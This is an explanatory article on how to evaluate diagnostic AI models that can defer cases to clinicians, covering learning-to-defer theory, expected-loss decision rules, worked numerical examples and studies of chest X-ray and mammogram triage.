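# Diagnostic AI that can defer to a clinician: how to evaluate it

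## What a diagnostic model with a deferral option does

A diagnostic model with a deferral option either returns a diagnosis for a patient's case or defers, which means it passes the case to a clinician without giving a diagnosis. A function called the deferral rule determines which it does for each case. The model, the rule and the clinician together make up a deferring system.

Interest in these systems comes largely from staff shortages. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) states that chest X-rays account for about 40% of diagnostic imaging and that the UK has roughly 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Many of those X-rays show nothing wrong, so a model that could safely report the normal ones would give radiologists more time for the rest.

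*AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises a Danish study of 1,961 patients. A commercial AI tool gave each X-ray a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an abnormal finding. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the tool reported every X-ray below a certain score as normal and left the others to radiologists. One X-ray, from a 67-year-old woman, showed a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless patch of thickened tissue on the lining of the lung. The tool would have reported this X-ray as normal at the loosest cut-off they examined, but left it to a radiologist at the two stricter ones. The radiologist who read it in ordinary practice noticed the tumour and referred her for a CT scan.

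Products that work this way are on sale in Europe. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes its product ChestLink, which reports an X-ray only when it rates the X-ray as highly certain to be free of abnormalities. According to Nash and colleagues, Oxipit received the first class IIb CE mark, a European certification for medical devices, for autonomously reporting normal chest X-rays. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reported that the Berlin company Vara announced the same class of certification in September 2026 for a system that clears some mammograms. Autonomous reporting is still illegal in the UK because radiation rules there require a human to sign off every report.

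### Measures of diagnostic accuracy

Any accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the best available determination of whether the patient has the disease, such as a biopsy or a period of follow-up. In the Danish study, two chest radiologists who did not see the tool's output labelled 1,231 of the 1,961 X-rays "remarkable" (at least one abnormal finding) and 730 "unremarkable". Their labels are a weaker standard than a biopsy, because the radiologists also miss a tumour that is too faint to see on the X-ray.

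Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition. Here it was 1,231 out of 1,961, or 62.8%, which is high because these were hospital patients with a median age of 72.

At the loosest cut-off, the percentages that RSNA gives work out to roughly the following counts.

| | Remarkable | Unremarkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to a radiologist | 1,206 | 345 | 1,551 |
| Reported as normal by the tool | 25 | 385 | 410 |
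| Total | 1,231 | 730 | 1,961 |

The tool answers 410 cases itself. These are the retained cases, and their share of the total, 21%, is the coverage. The other 1,551 are the deferred cases, so the deferral rate is 79%.

Cochrane's *What are diagnostic test accuracy reviews* defines sensitivity as the proportion of people with the condition whom the test correctly detects. The tool's sensitivity is 98% (1,206 of 1,231). Specificity is the proportion of people without the condition whom the test correctly identifies as not having it. The tool's specificity is 52.7% (385 of 730).

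Predictive values start from the test result instead of the patient's true state. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. The tool would report 410 X-rays as normal and be correct on 385 of them, which gives a negative predictive value of 94%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. If passing an X-ray on counts as a positive result, this value is 1,206 out of 1,551, or 78%.

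Both predictive values change with prevalence. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence review, puts the prevalence of abnormality in chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. At 10% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool's negative predictive value would rise to 99.6% and its positive predictive value would fall to about 19%. A clinic that screens mostly healthy people could therefore report a higher negative predictive value than a hospital using the same tool.

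The decision threshold is the score at which the output changes, in this case from "normal" to "pass to a radiologist". Moving it reduces one type of error but increases the other. At the strictest threshold in the Danish study, sensitivity was 99.9%, and the tool would have missed about one remarkable X-ray instead of 25. But specificity dropped to 24.5%, so it would have cleared about 179 normal X-rays instead of 385. Nash and colleagues found the same trade-off in other studies, which had specificities between 28% and 67% when they set the threshold for a sensitivity above 99%.

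A model can also have two thresholds. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, Google DeepMind, 2023) presents CoDoC, a research system that accepts the underlying model's answer when the score is very low (no disease) or very high (disease) and defers the cases in between. In ChestLink and the Danish set-up, by contrast, the software reports only normal X-rays and people diagnose all disease.

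The 98% in the Danish study counts every remarkable X-ray that the tool passes on as a detection, but a radiologist still has to find the abnormality. The original radiology reports missed 158 of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. One of the missed X-rays was of a 30-year-old woman with enlarged lymph nodes at the root of the lung. The tool would have passed her X-ray on at every threshold, but the radiology report missed the nodes.

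Much of the clinical evidence on these systems comes from breast screening, which uses some terms of its own. In double reading, the usual practice in Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram. A recall is a decision to call a screened woman back for further tests, and it counts as a positive result. If 30 of 1,000 screened women are called back, the recall rate is 3%. Women who are not recalled do not normally have a biopsy, so the reference standard for them is whether cancer is found later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram but missed by the readers, while others grew afterwards.

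### Advice, reordered worklists and unanswered cases

Several other uses of diagnostic AI look like deferral, and evidence about them does not carry over to it automatically.

Diagnostic models are most commonly used to advise clinicians. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported the US clearance of qXR-Detect, software from Qure.ai that draws boxes around suspicious regions on a chest X-ray. A physician looks at the image and the boxes and then makes the diagnosis. The software may change that diagnosis, for better or worse, but a clinician decides every result. With deferral, the 410 patients whose X-rays the tool reported as normal would get a result that no clinician had decided. Studies of advice measure how much clinicians improve when they see the model's output, so they are of little help in judging cases that no clinician sees.

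Other software reorders the worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist, so that suspicious ones come first. The US device regulator, the FDA (2020), specified in its definition of this class of product that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The largest test of such software on chest X-rays is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial reported by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Five English hospital trusts switched the prioritisation on or off by day, over 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. A mistake by reordering software delays a reading that still happens eventually, whereas if a deferring system wrongly keeps a case, there may be no later reading to catch the error.

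A model can also abstain without anyone following up the deferred case. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on single slices of brain MRI scans. It accepted an answer if the model's stated confidence reached a threshold and otherwise counted the slice as deferred. On slices from patients with treated brain tumours, no threshold brought any model's error rate among accepted answers down to 5%. At a 10% error rate, the best model's answers were accepted on 24.4% of the slices, and no other model's were accepted on more than 2.5%.

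That is a useful negative result about stated confidence. But no clinician read the deferred slices, so even with the best model, three quarters of the material has no final decision to mark right or wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues say their coverage figure measures how much of the task a model could automate, not the effect on clinical work. A model can always improve its error rate on accepted answers by deferring more of the hard cases, which somebody in the hospital must still diagnose.

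### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than medical AI. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimal rejection rule for a pattern recognition system and derived a general relation between the system's error and rejection rates. Later work adopted a version in which each rejection has a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a rejection, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

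A fixed penalty for each rejected case is a reasonable simplification when nothing is known about who handles those cases, but it suits a clinic poorly because a doctor is better at some cases than at others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the actual decision-maker's loss on each case, and named the approach learning to defer. They proved that the older reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on every case.

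Their medical example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. If deferring carries a fixed penalty, the model should pass those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. A model should also sometimes defer a case it would probably get right, because the doctor can order more tests and is even more likely to get it right.

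Training such a system requires knowing how the expert performs. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, used samples of the expert's past decisions and treated deferral as one more label the model could choose. Their training objective is "consistent", meaning that minimising it perfectly would yield the best possible combination of classifier and deferral rule. When they trained a network on a standard set of small photographs using their own implementation of the earlier objective from Madras and colleagues, it learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images shrank towards zero while the expert's loss did not change, so the classifier always looked like the better choice.

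Neither paper provides much evidence about real doctors, though. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-ray experiments. CoDoC came closer to practice, with a deferral rule that learns from an existing model's score, a clinician's recorded opinion, and the true diagnosis for each case, as established by biopsy or other follow-up. On a large UK mammogram dataset, Dvijotham and Cemgil reported 25% fewer false positives than under commonly used clinical workflows, with no loss of true positives. The workflow they tested was still hypothetical. The clinicians had formed their opinions before any deferral rule existed, and they may read mammograms differently once a machine selects their cases.

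### What deferral adds to evaluation

For an ordinary diagnostic test, an evaluator compares each result with the reference standard and counts the errors. For a system that can defer, the evaluator also needs to know whether the model or the clinician decided each case, what the other would have decided, and what happened to the patient.

The first mostly requires keeping records, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show it. In the Danish example, radiologists would still read 79% of the X-rays, so the overall accuracy would largely reflect their work. If it fell after a year, a hospital could not tell from that figure whether the model or the radiologists had got worse.

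It is harder to learn what the other party would have decided. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, compare this to judging a drug, where a patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody observes both results. In their hospital example, doctors diagnose some patients and a model diagnoses the rest, so each patient has only one diagnosis on file. A hospital can often run the model on the deferred cases afterwards at almost no cost, but it has to pay a doctor to read the cases the model kept. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals would also lose their usual audits of disagreement between readers, and they suggest having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. The Danish researchers did not face this problem, because every X-ray in their study already had a radiologist's report.

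Errors that count the same in a table can have very different consequences for the patient. When the Danish researchers set the tool to the same 87.2% sensitivity as the radiology reports, both missed the same number of X-rays, but the tool's misses were on average more clinically serious. Louis Lind Plesner, the lead author, thinks this is because radiologists, unlike the tool, interpret an image in light of the patient's situation.

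Faster reporting may not speed up the rest of a patient's care. In LungIMPACT, the 13 hours saved in reporting did not lead to earlier CT scans or significantly earlier diagnoses. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the hospitals had too little capacity to report immediately and to arrange the next tests and appointments. Their trial tested reordering rather than deferral, but patients would face the same queues if a deferring system sped up their reports.

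## Deferral as one of the model's actions

An ordinary diagnostic model has two possible outputs for a case, "healthy" and "diseased". The option to defer adds a third, so the model's action space (the set of actions it can take) becomes {healthy, diseased, defer}. Once we assign a loss to every possible result, the best action for a case is the one with the lowest expected loss. The same rule applies to deferral, except that its loss depends on the clinician.

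Palomba and colleagues write the three parts of a deferring system as functions. The model f takes the data x on a case, such as an X-ray, and returns a diagnosis f(x). The deferral rule g returns 0 if the model should answer and 1 if it should defer, and h(x) is the clinician's diagnosis. The final decision is f(x) when g(x) = 0 and h(x) when g(x) = 1. The notation h(x) is a simplification, because the clinician may also use information that isn't in x and isn't available to the deferral rule, such as the patient's history or the result of another test.

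### Expected loss and the best rule

Let y be the patient's true state, ℓ the cost of a decision given that state (zero if the decision is right), and r the cost of having a clinician review the case. The expected loss of the whole system is an average over patients:

L(f, g) = E[ (1 − g(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) + g(x) × (ℓ(h(x), y) + r) ]

The first half of the loss applies only to cases the model retains, and the second half only to cases it defers. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this form and lets the review cost vary, since a specialist's time may be scarcer on some days than on others. The review cost could also include the harm to a patient who has to wait for the review.

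A department with a fixed number of radiologists may prefer a limit on how many cases it receives. The problem then becomes:

minimise L(f, g) subject to E[g(x)] ≤ b

where b is the highest deferral rate the department will accept.

Without a cap, the deferral rule can treat each case on its own, and the total is lowest when the expected cost of every single case is as low as possible. The best rule is therefore to defer a case if

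E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x] + r < E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x]

The model should defer when the expected loss from the clinician's errors, plus the loss assigned to the review itself, is lower than the expected loss from the model's own errors.

When deferrals are capped, the best rule defers the cases where deferral would help most, up to the cap. In practice, developers estimate a "reject score" for each case, which is high when the clinician is more likely than the model to be right, and defer every case above some threshold. Palomba and colleagues credit Okati and colleagues (2021) with proving that such a threshold is optimal. To meet a cap of 20%, developers would set the threshold so that 20% of a separate set of past cases score above it. The cap then holds only on average, so radiologists could still receive more cases than they planned for in a week with many difficult ones.

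### A worked example

Suppose the penalty is 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a clinician's review. One missed disease then counts as much as 20 false alarms or 200 reviews. These penalties suit an early test, where a "diseased" result leads to further tests rather than straight to treatment.

Let p be the model's probability that the patient has the disease, and assume it is accurate. The expected loss is 20p for answering "healthy" and 1 − p for answering "diseased". The two are equal at p = 1/21, or about 0.048. Without a deferral option, the model should answer "diseased" above this decision threshold and "healthy" below it.

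Now suppose the clinician has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, whatever the value of p. Missed disease then adds 0.1 × 20 × p = 2p to the expected cost of deferring, and false alarms add 0.1 × (1 − p). With 0.1 for the review, the total is 0.2 + 1.9p. Deferring has a lower expected cost than answering "healthy" when 20p > 0.2 + 1.9p, or p > 0.011, and a lower expected cost than answering "diseased" when 1 − p > 0.2 + 1.9p, or p < 0.276. The model should therefore defer when the probability of disease is between about 0.011 and 0.276.

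| Probability of disease | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "diseased" | Cost of deferring | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.21 | Healthy |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.24 | Defer |
| 0.048 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.29 | Defer |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 | Defer |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 1.15 | Diseased |

The band lies around the decision threshold of 0.048, where deferral helps most, and does not include 0.5. The diagnosis is most uncertain at 0.5, but there is little doubt that a patient with an even chance of a serious disease needs further tests. Deferring to a clinician who misses one diseased patient in ten only adds the risk that the disease is missed.

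If both kinds of error had a loss of 1, the same clinician would be worth consulting when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so "defer whenever the model is less than 80% sure" would be the right rule. That rule leads to poor choices when a missed disease has a loss of 20. At p = 0.1, for example, the model would answer, although even its better answer has an expected loss of 0.90, compared with 0.39 for deferral.

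Because the lower edge of the band is close to 1%, small errors in the model's probabilities matter. If the model assigns a 0.5% probability of disease to each patient in a group where 2% have the disease, it will classify them as healthy, with an expected loss of 0.40 per patient, compared with 0.24 for deferral.

The edges of the band also depend heavily on the assumption that the clinician is equally good at every value of p. If the clinician caught only 70% of the disease in uncertain cases, the upper edge would fall from 0.276 to 0.116. On the other hand, clinicians probably miss fewer than 10% of the cases in which disease is obvious. With a sensitivity of 99% at p = 0.5, deferral would cost 0.25, half as much as the model's own answer. Before it can place the edges, a hospital therefore needs to know how its clinicians perform on different kinds of cases, not just their overall sensitivity.

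A cap on deferral has the same effect as a higher penalty for each review. If the cap leaves room only for cases in which deferral saves at least 0.3, the deferral band shrinks to 0.028–0.172, exactly as it would with no cap and a review penalty of 0.4. If the penalty were above about 0.76, the model should never defer.

### Training the model and the rule

Developers can train f and g together (one-stage or joint training), or keep an existing model fixed and train only the rule (two-stage training).

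The usual methods for training neural networks need a loss that changes smoothly. In joint training, the expected loss changes in jumps, because a small change in the rule can flip a case from retained to deferred. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss treats deferral as one more label. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a paper on software that outlines structures in medical images, traces how later researchers extended this approach to several experts and to two-stage training. It also applies deferral to individual pixels, so the "case" a model defers can be a single pixel rather than a whole patient.

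In joint training, the factor (1 − g(x)) removes the model's errors on deferred cases from the expected loss, so training can concentrate on the cases the model will keep. But the model's diagnoses on deferred cases may be poor, since nothing in the objective rewards getting them right. This can mislead an evaluator who measures the effect of deferral on those cases as the clinician's accuracy minus the accuracy the model would have had. The effect may look large only because the developers never trained the model for those cases. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on all cases.

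Two-stage training is easier to fit into a hospital. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that medical models are often large or proprietary, so changing them is expensive or forbidden. CoDoC also leaves the underlying model unchanged. If the clinicians change, the hospital has to retrain only the deferral rule. The researchers in the Danish chest X-ray study used an even simpler method, choosing their cut-offs without any data on which cases radiologists read well.

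Theory gives some assurance that training on a surrogate leads to good decisions, but the guarantee is weak in practice. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider a choice among fixed experts, one of which could be the model, and train only the rule that chooses. Let C be the highest cost any choice can have, and let u be how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum when training ends. They prove that the expected cost of the resulting decisions is at most 2√(C × u) above the best possible. In the worked example, C is 20.1, the cost of a missed disease plus a review, so guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the best would require u to be below about 0.0001. The rule may do much better than this worst case, but only a test on new cases can show whether it does.

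### Other action spaces

Many systems give the model fewer actions than {healthy, diseased, defer}, or different ones. A rule-out system has only {normal, defer}. ChestLink works this way, as did the system in AITIC, a breast screening trial. With the costs of the worked example, such a system should defer every case with a probability of disease above 0.011, because it cannot label a case diseased.

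If several clinicians are available, the model must also choose whom to ask. Montreuil and colleagues show that the best rule picks the expert with the lowest sum of expected error cost and consultation fee. Suppose the clinician in the worked example is a general radiologist, and a chest specialist with 97% sensitivity and 95% specificity costs 0.3 per review. The general radiologist should get the cases with a disease probability between 0.011 and 0.111, and the specialist those between 0.111 and 0.419. The specialist is accurate enough to be worth consulting about some patients whom the model would otherwise have called diseased.

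In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, the software helped decide whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram in such a system, so the worst outcome of a wrong choice is a missing second opinion. If a second reader raised sensitivity from 90% to 95% without changing specificity, the expected loss would fall by 0.05 × 20 × p, which equals p. If the second reading itself added a loss of 0.1, it would be worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1.

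| Actions | Cases that a person reads | Best rule with the costs above |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, diseased, defer | Deferred cases | Defer between 0.011 and 0.276 |
| Normal, defer | Every case not cleared as normal | Defer above 0.011 |
| Healthy, diseased, general radiologist, specialist | Deferred cases | General radiologist from 0.011 to 0.111, specialist from 0.111 to 0.419 |
| One reader, two readers | Every case | Add the second reader above 0.1 |
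| Healthy, diseased, defer without advice, defer with advice | Deferred cases | Depends on how the advice changes the clinician's errors |

The rules in the table depend on invented accuracies, but they show why a deferral rate means little unless we know which actions the system can take. A rule-out system and a system with all three actions could defer very different numbers of cases, even with the same model and clinician.

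### Showing or withholding the model's advice

When a model defers, it can still show the clinician its own estimate. This may help a clinician who has overlooked something, or mislead one who was right. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies only the choice of whether to show extra information. A person decides every case, and the rule determines whether that person sees the information. The value of showing it is the expected loss from the person's errors without the information minus the expected loss with it. If the system may show it only in a limited number of cases, the best rule works like the capped deferral rule, picking the cases with the highest value and skipping any where the value is negative.

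One study tested when to show people a model's prediction, using recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without help and 76% when they saw the prediction on every email. A learned rule that could show the prediction on up to 30% of emails raised accuracy to about 81%. A rule that showed it wherever a classifier was unsure never beat showing nothing, because the prediction does not necessarily help in uncertain cases.

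Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 participants, comparing the learned rule with letting people decide when to ask for help. On noisy photographs, accuracy was 80% under the learned rule and 77% when participants decided. On emails there was no significant difference, possibly because participants followed advice less often when they hadn't asked for it (85% of the time, compared with 96% when they had). None of the participants was making a medical decision, but clinicians could also be less willing to follow unrequested advice from a deferring system.

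The most relevant clinical study suggests that withholding advice can itself change what clinicians do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination, and the model predicted each one separately. On conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of those predictions. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had without AI.

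The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system cannot select so well, because it does not know the diagnoses. The result also shows that the simple expected loss is incomplete, because its h(x) depends only on the case and not on what the system displays. Gao and colleagues let the distribution of the clinician's answers depend on the display, so that "defer silently", "defer with a warning" and "defer with a prediction" become separate actions with separate losses.

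Adding these actions makes the rule harder to train. Montreuil and colleagues prove that training can favour the wrong reader when one part of the rule learns to choose a reader, another learns to choose whether to show advice, and their training losses are multiplied. In their example, one reader has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reader without advice. But with one common form of the training loss, the combined scores are 0.60 for the first reader and 0.40 for the second, which favours the second. The scores count the first reader's high loss with advice, even though the system would never show that advice.

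It is also unclear how much the extra actions help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave the rest to humans along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added a negligible benefit over only automating the confident cases. In an earlier experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), they concluded that the best system would give cases either to humans or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help.

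### The three-way choice on 324 chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from the same radiology experiment. The dataset, Collab-CXR, contains professional radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, with and without predictions from an AI tool. Five chest radiologists provided the reference standard because most of the findings they assessed have no definitive test (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025, *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*).

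Sun and colleagues kept the AI tool fixed and trained a rule to choose among three actions: accept the tool's answer, defer to the radiologists without advice, or defer to them with advice. They did this for each of 14 pathologies, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They had to pool the radiologists' readings and treat them as one reader's, because no single group of radiologists had read all the X-rays.

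| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI tool alone | 92.0% |
| Pooled radiologists with AI advice | 92.3% |
| Best rule with two actions (AI tool or radiologists without advice) | 92.0% |
| Best rule with three actions | 97.5% |

The best three-way rule deferred 38.2% of decisions and removed about two thirds of the errors the radiologists made with AI advice. The two-way rule was no better than the AI tool alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small training set. A simple network trained to predict whether each reader would be right did better than one trained on a formal surrogate loss, which reached no more than 94.4%.

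Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger datasets. The three-way rule reached 98.8% on CheXpert and 96.9% on VinDr-CXR, while the two-way rule reached 95.0% and 95.3%. Both datasets include real readings by unaided radiologists but none with AI advice, so the researchers simulated the readings with advice and the AI tool's answers. The results therefore provide little evidence of how radiologists would actually respond to advice.

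The most puzzling result is that the rule reached 97.5% accuracy when its only input was the name of the pathology. Adding features of the X-ray lowered the same network's accuracy to about 94%. A rule that receives only the name must make the same choice for every patient when asked about a given pathology. It might send every question about cardiomegaly to the AI tool, for instance, and every question about pneumonia to the radiologists. The rule is a table with 14 entries, one for each pathology, so it cannot pick out difficult X-rays.

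Such a table can work well if the readers have very different strengths. Rare pathologies may account for some of the differences. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) note in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* that radiologists in these data are generally highly accurate on rare pathologies because they correctly report them as absent. If a pathology is present in 2% of X-rays, a reader who never reports it is 98% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. The rule could gain accuracy without finding more disease, by sending rare pathologies to whichever reader seldom reports them. Sun and colleagues report accuracy but not sensitivity, so their results cannot rule this out.

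The average gain of 5.2 percentage points over radiologists with advice is hard to explain. If all 14 pathologies count equally, it is equivalent to a gain of 24 points on each of three pathologies and nothing on the others. When Sun and colleagues simulated the larger datasets, they aimed to match the pattern in Collab-CXR and placed radiologists with advice between the AI tool and unaided radiologists in all but 7% to 14% of cases. If the real readings follow that pattern, advice is seldom the best option, and a table limited to the AI tool and unaided radiologists should do almost as well as one with all three choices. But the two-way rule gained nothing. Sun and colleagues compare their rules only with single readers. A useful check would be to assign each pathology to its most accurate reader in the training data and measure the result on new X-rays. Until someone does this, the 97.5%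 figure is weak evidence for case-by-case deferral.

The 38.2% deferral rate is a share of decisions about single pathologies, not of patients, so it doesn't show how many X-rays a radiologist would still have to open. A rule based on pathology names defers the same ones on every X-ray. If it deferred five of the 14 pathologies, a radiologist would have to open all 324 X-rays.

Gao and colleagues found a much smaller gain with the same 324 X-rays and the same three actions. They trained on 259 X-rays and tested on the other 65, for two broad categories of finding, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality. Their score was 1 minus the distance between the reported probability and the correct answer. With no penalty for reviews, their rule scored about 0.025 higher than using radiologists with AI advice on every case. With a penalty of 0.02 per review, it still involved a radiologist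 in 54% of the airspace opacity cases but in under 2% of the cardiomediastinal cases. With a penalty of 0.10, it used only the AI tool. Their score is not comparable with Sun and colleagues' accuracy, and 65 X-rays are too few to measure such a small gain precisely. But their rule did use the image and adjust to the review penalty, as a deferral rule should.

Averaging the radiologists' assessments also hides how much they differ. Yu and colleagues studied 140 of the radiologists individually and found that their sensitivity without AI ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%. AI advice reduced some radiologists' errors and increased others', and neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who would benefit. An average over several readers may also be more accurate than a typical member of the group, because individual mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a hospital that defers a case usually gets one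 radiologist's opinion.

The deferral band in the worked example would shrink to between 0.027 and 0.052 for a radiologist with a sensitivity of 20%, even if their specificity were 99%. A rule built for the 90% clinician would also send this radiologist patients with a 20% probability of disease. Deferring such a patient would have an expected loss of about 3.3, four times that of the model answering "diseased".

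## Sensitivity and specificity when some cases are deferred

Expected loss combines missed disease and false alarms into one number, so it depends on the penalty chosen for each. Clinical studies usually report the two separately, as sensitivity and specificity. For a deferring system, both should cover the final decisions on all patients, whether the model or a clinician made them.

A diseased patient can get a correct diagnosis in two ways. Either the model retains the case and detects the disease, or it defers the case and the clinician detects it. If d₁ is the share of diseased patients whom the model defers, then

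system sensitivity = (1 − d₁) × (model's sensitivity on retained cases) + d₁ × (clinician's sensitivity on deferred cases)

Specificity works the same way, with d₀ as the share of healthy patients whom the model defers:

system specificity = (1 − d₀) × (model's specificity on retained cases) + d₀ × (clinician's specificity on deferred cases)

### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital uses a deferring system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The counts below are invented.

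| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 900 |
| **Retained cases** | 60 | 740 |
| Model correct | 57 | 703 |
| Clinician would have been correct | 54 | 666 |
| **Deferred cases** | 40 | 160 |
| Clinician correct | 28 | 128 |
| Model would have been correct | 22 | 120 |

The model detects 57 of the 60 diseased patients it retains (95%), and the clinician detects 28 of the 40 deferred ones (70%). System sensitivity is therefore 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. Among healthy patients, the model correctly classifies 703 of the 740 it retains (95%) and the clinician 128 of the 160 deferred (80%), so system specificity is 831 out of 900, or 92.3%. Neither figure uses the two "would have been correct" rows, but comparing the system with the model or the clinician working alone requires them.

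The weights for sensitivity are the shares of diseased patients that the model retains and defers, not the shares of all patients. In the example, the model defers 20% of all patients but 40% of the diseased ones. Weighting by the overall deferral rate would give a sensitivity of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% and overlook five missed patients. Diseased patients are likely to be deferred more often than others whenever the deferral rule works as intended, because the rule should defer cases in which disease is hard to rule out. In the example, 20% of the deferred patients have the disease, compared with 7.5% of the retained ones.

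The clinician's sensitivity also has to come from the deferred cases. On the retained cases, the clinician would have detected 54 of 60, or 90%. Using that figure in the formula would give a system sensitivity of 93%, eight points too high.

A single figure for the whole system can hide large differences between groups of patients. The system's negative predictive value is 98.2%, but three of the 706 patients whom the model declares healthy have the disease (0.4%), compared with 12 of the 140 whom the clinician declares healthy (8.6%). A doctor deciding how soon to see a patient again would want to know whether the model or the clinician declared that patient healthy.

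The clinician's performance on deferred cases is usually harder to measure precisely because it is based on fewer patients. With 28 correct out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the clinician's sensitivity is about 55% to 82%, compared with 86% to 98% for the model's sensitivity on retained cases. A study large enough to test the model may therefore have too few deferred patients with the disease to test the combined system of model and clinician.

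### Five ways to count a deferred case

Many studies of deferral lack a clinician's decision on the deferred cases or do not use it. They must count those cases some other way, and the choice of method can change the result more than using a better model would.

| Deferred cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 57/60 = 95% | 703/740 = 95% | How often is the model right when it answers? |
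| Counted as correct | 97/100 = 97% | 863/900 = 95.9% | How accurate would the system be if clinicians made no mistakes? |
| Counted as positive | 97/100 = 97% | 703/900 = 78.1% | How well does the model sort patients if everyone it defers goes on to further tests? |
| Counted as errors | 57/100 = 57% | 703/900 = 78.1% | How many patients does the model diagnose correctly by itself? |
| Followed to the final decision | 85/100 = 85% | 831/900 = 92.3% | How many patients get the correct diagnosis? |

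All five rows describe the same system on the same patients. Leaving out the deferred cases is reasonable if a doctor has an answer from the model and wants to know how far to trust it. But the 95% sensitivity then applies only to the 60 of 100 diseased patients for whom the model gave an answer. A study that reports this sensitivity should also report coverage separately for diseased and healthy patients, here 60% and 82%.

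Counting deferred cases as positive suits a rule-out system, and the 98% sensitivity in the Danish chest X-ray study was calculated this way. In the example, the sensitivity of 97% is correct for the model alone, which missed only three diseased patients. The clinician missed another 12, so the figure omits four fifths of the cases the whole system missed. The matching specificity of 78.1% is the share of healthy patients who need no clinician. This is useful for planning staffing, but it understates how well the system avoids false alarms.

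Even when clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases is unknown, a study can give limits for the whole system's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity must lie between 57%, if the clinician gets every deferred case wrong, and 97%, if the clinician gets every one right. These limits are 40 points apart because the model defers 40% of diseased patients. The limits for specificity are 17.8 points apart because the model defers 17.8% of patients without the disease. Deferring fewer patients or measuring clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases would narrow these ranges, but improving the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps would not.

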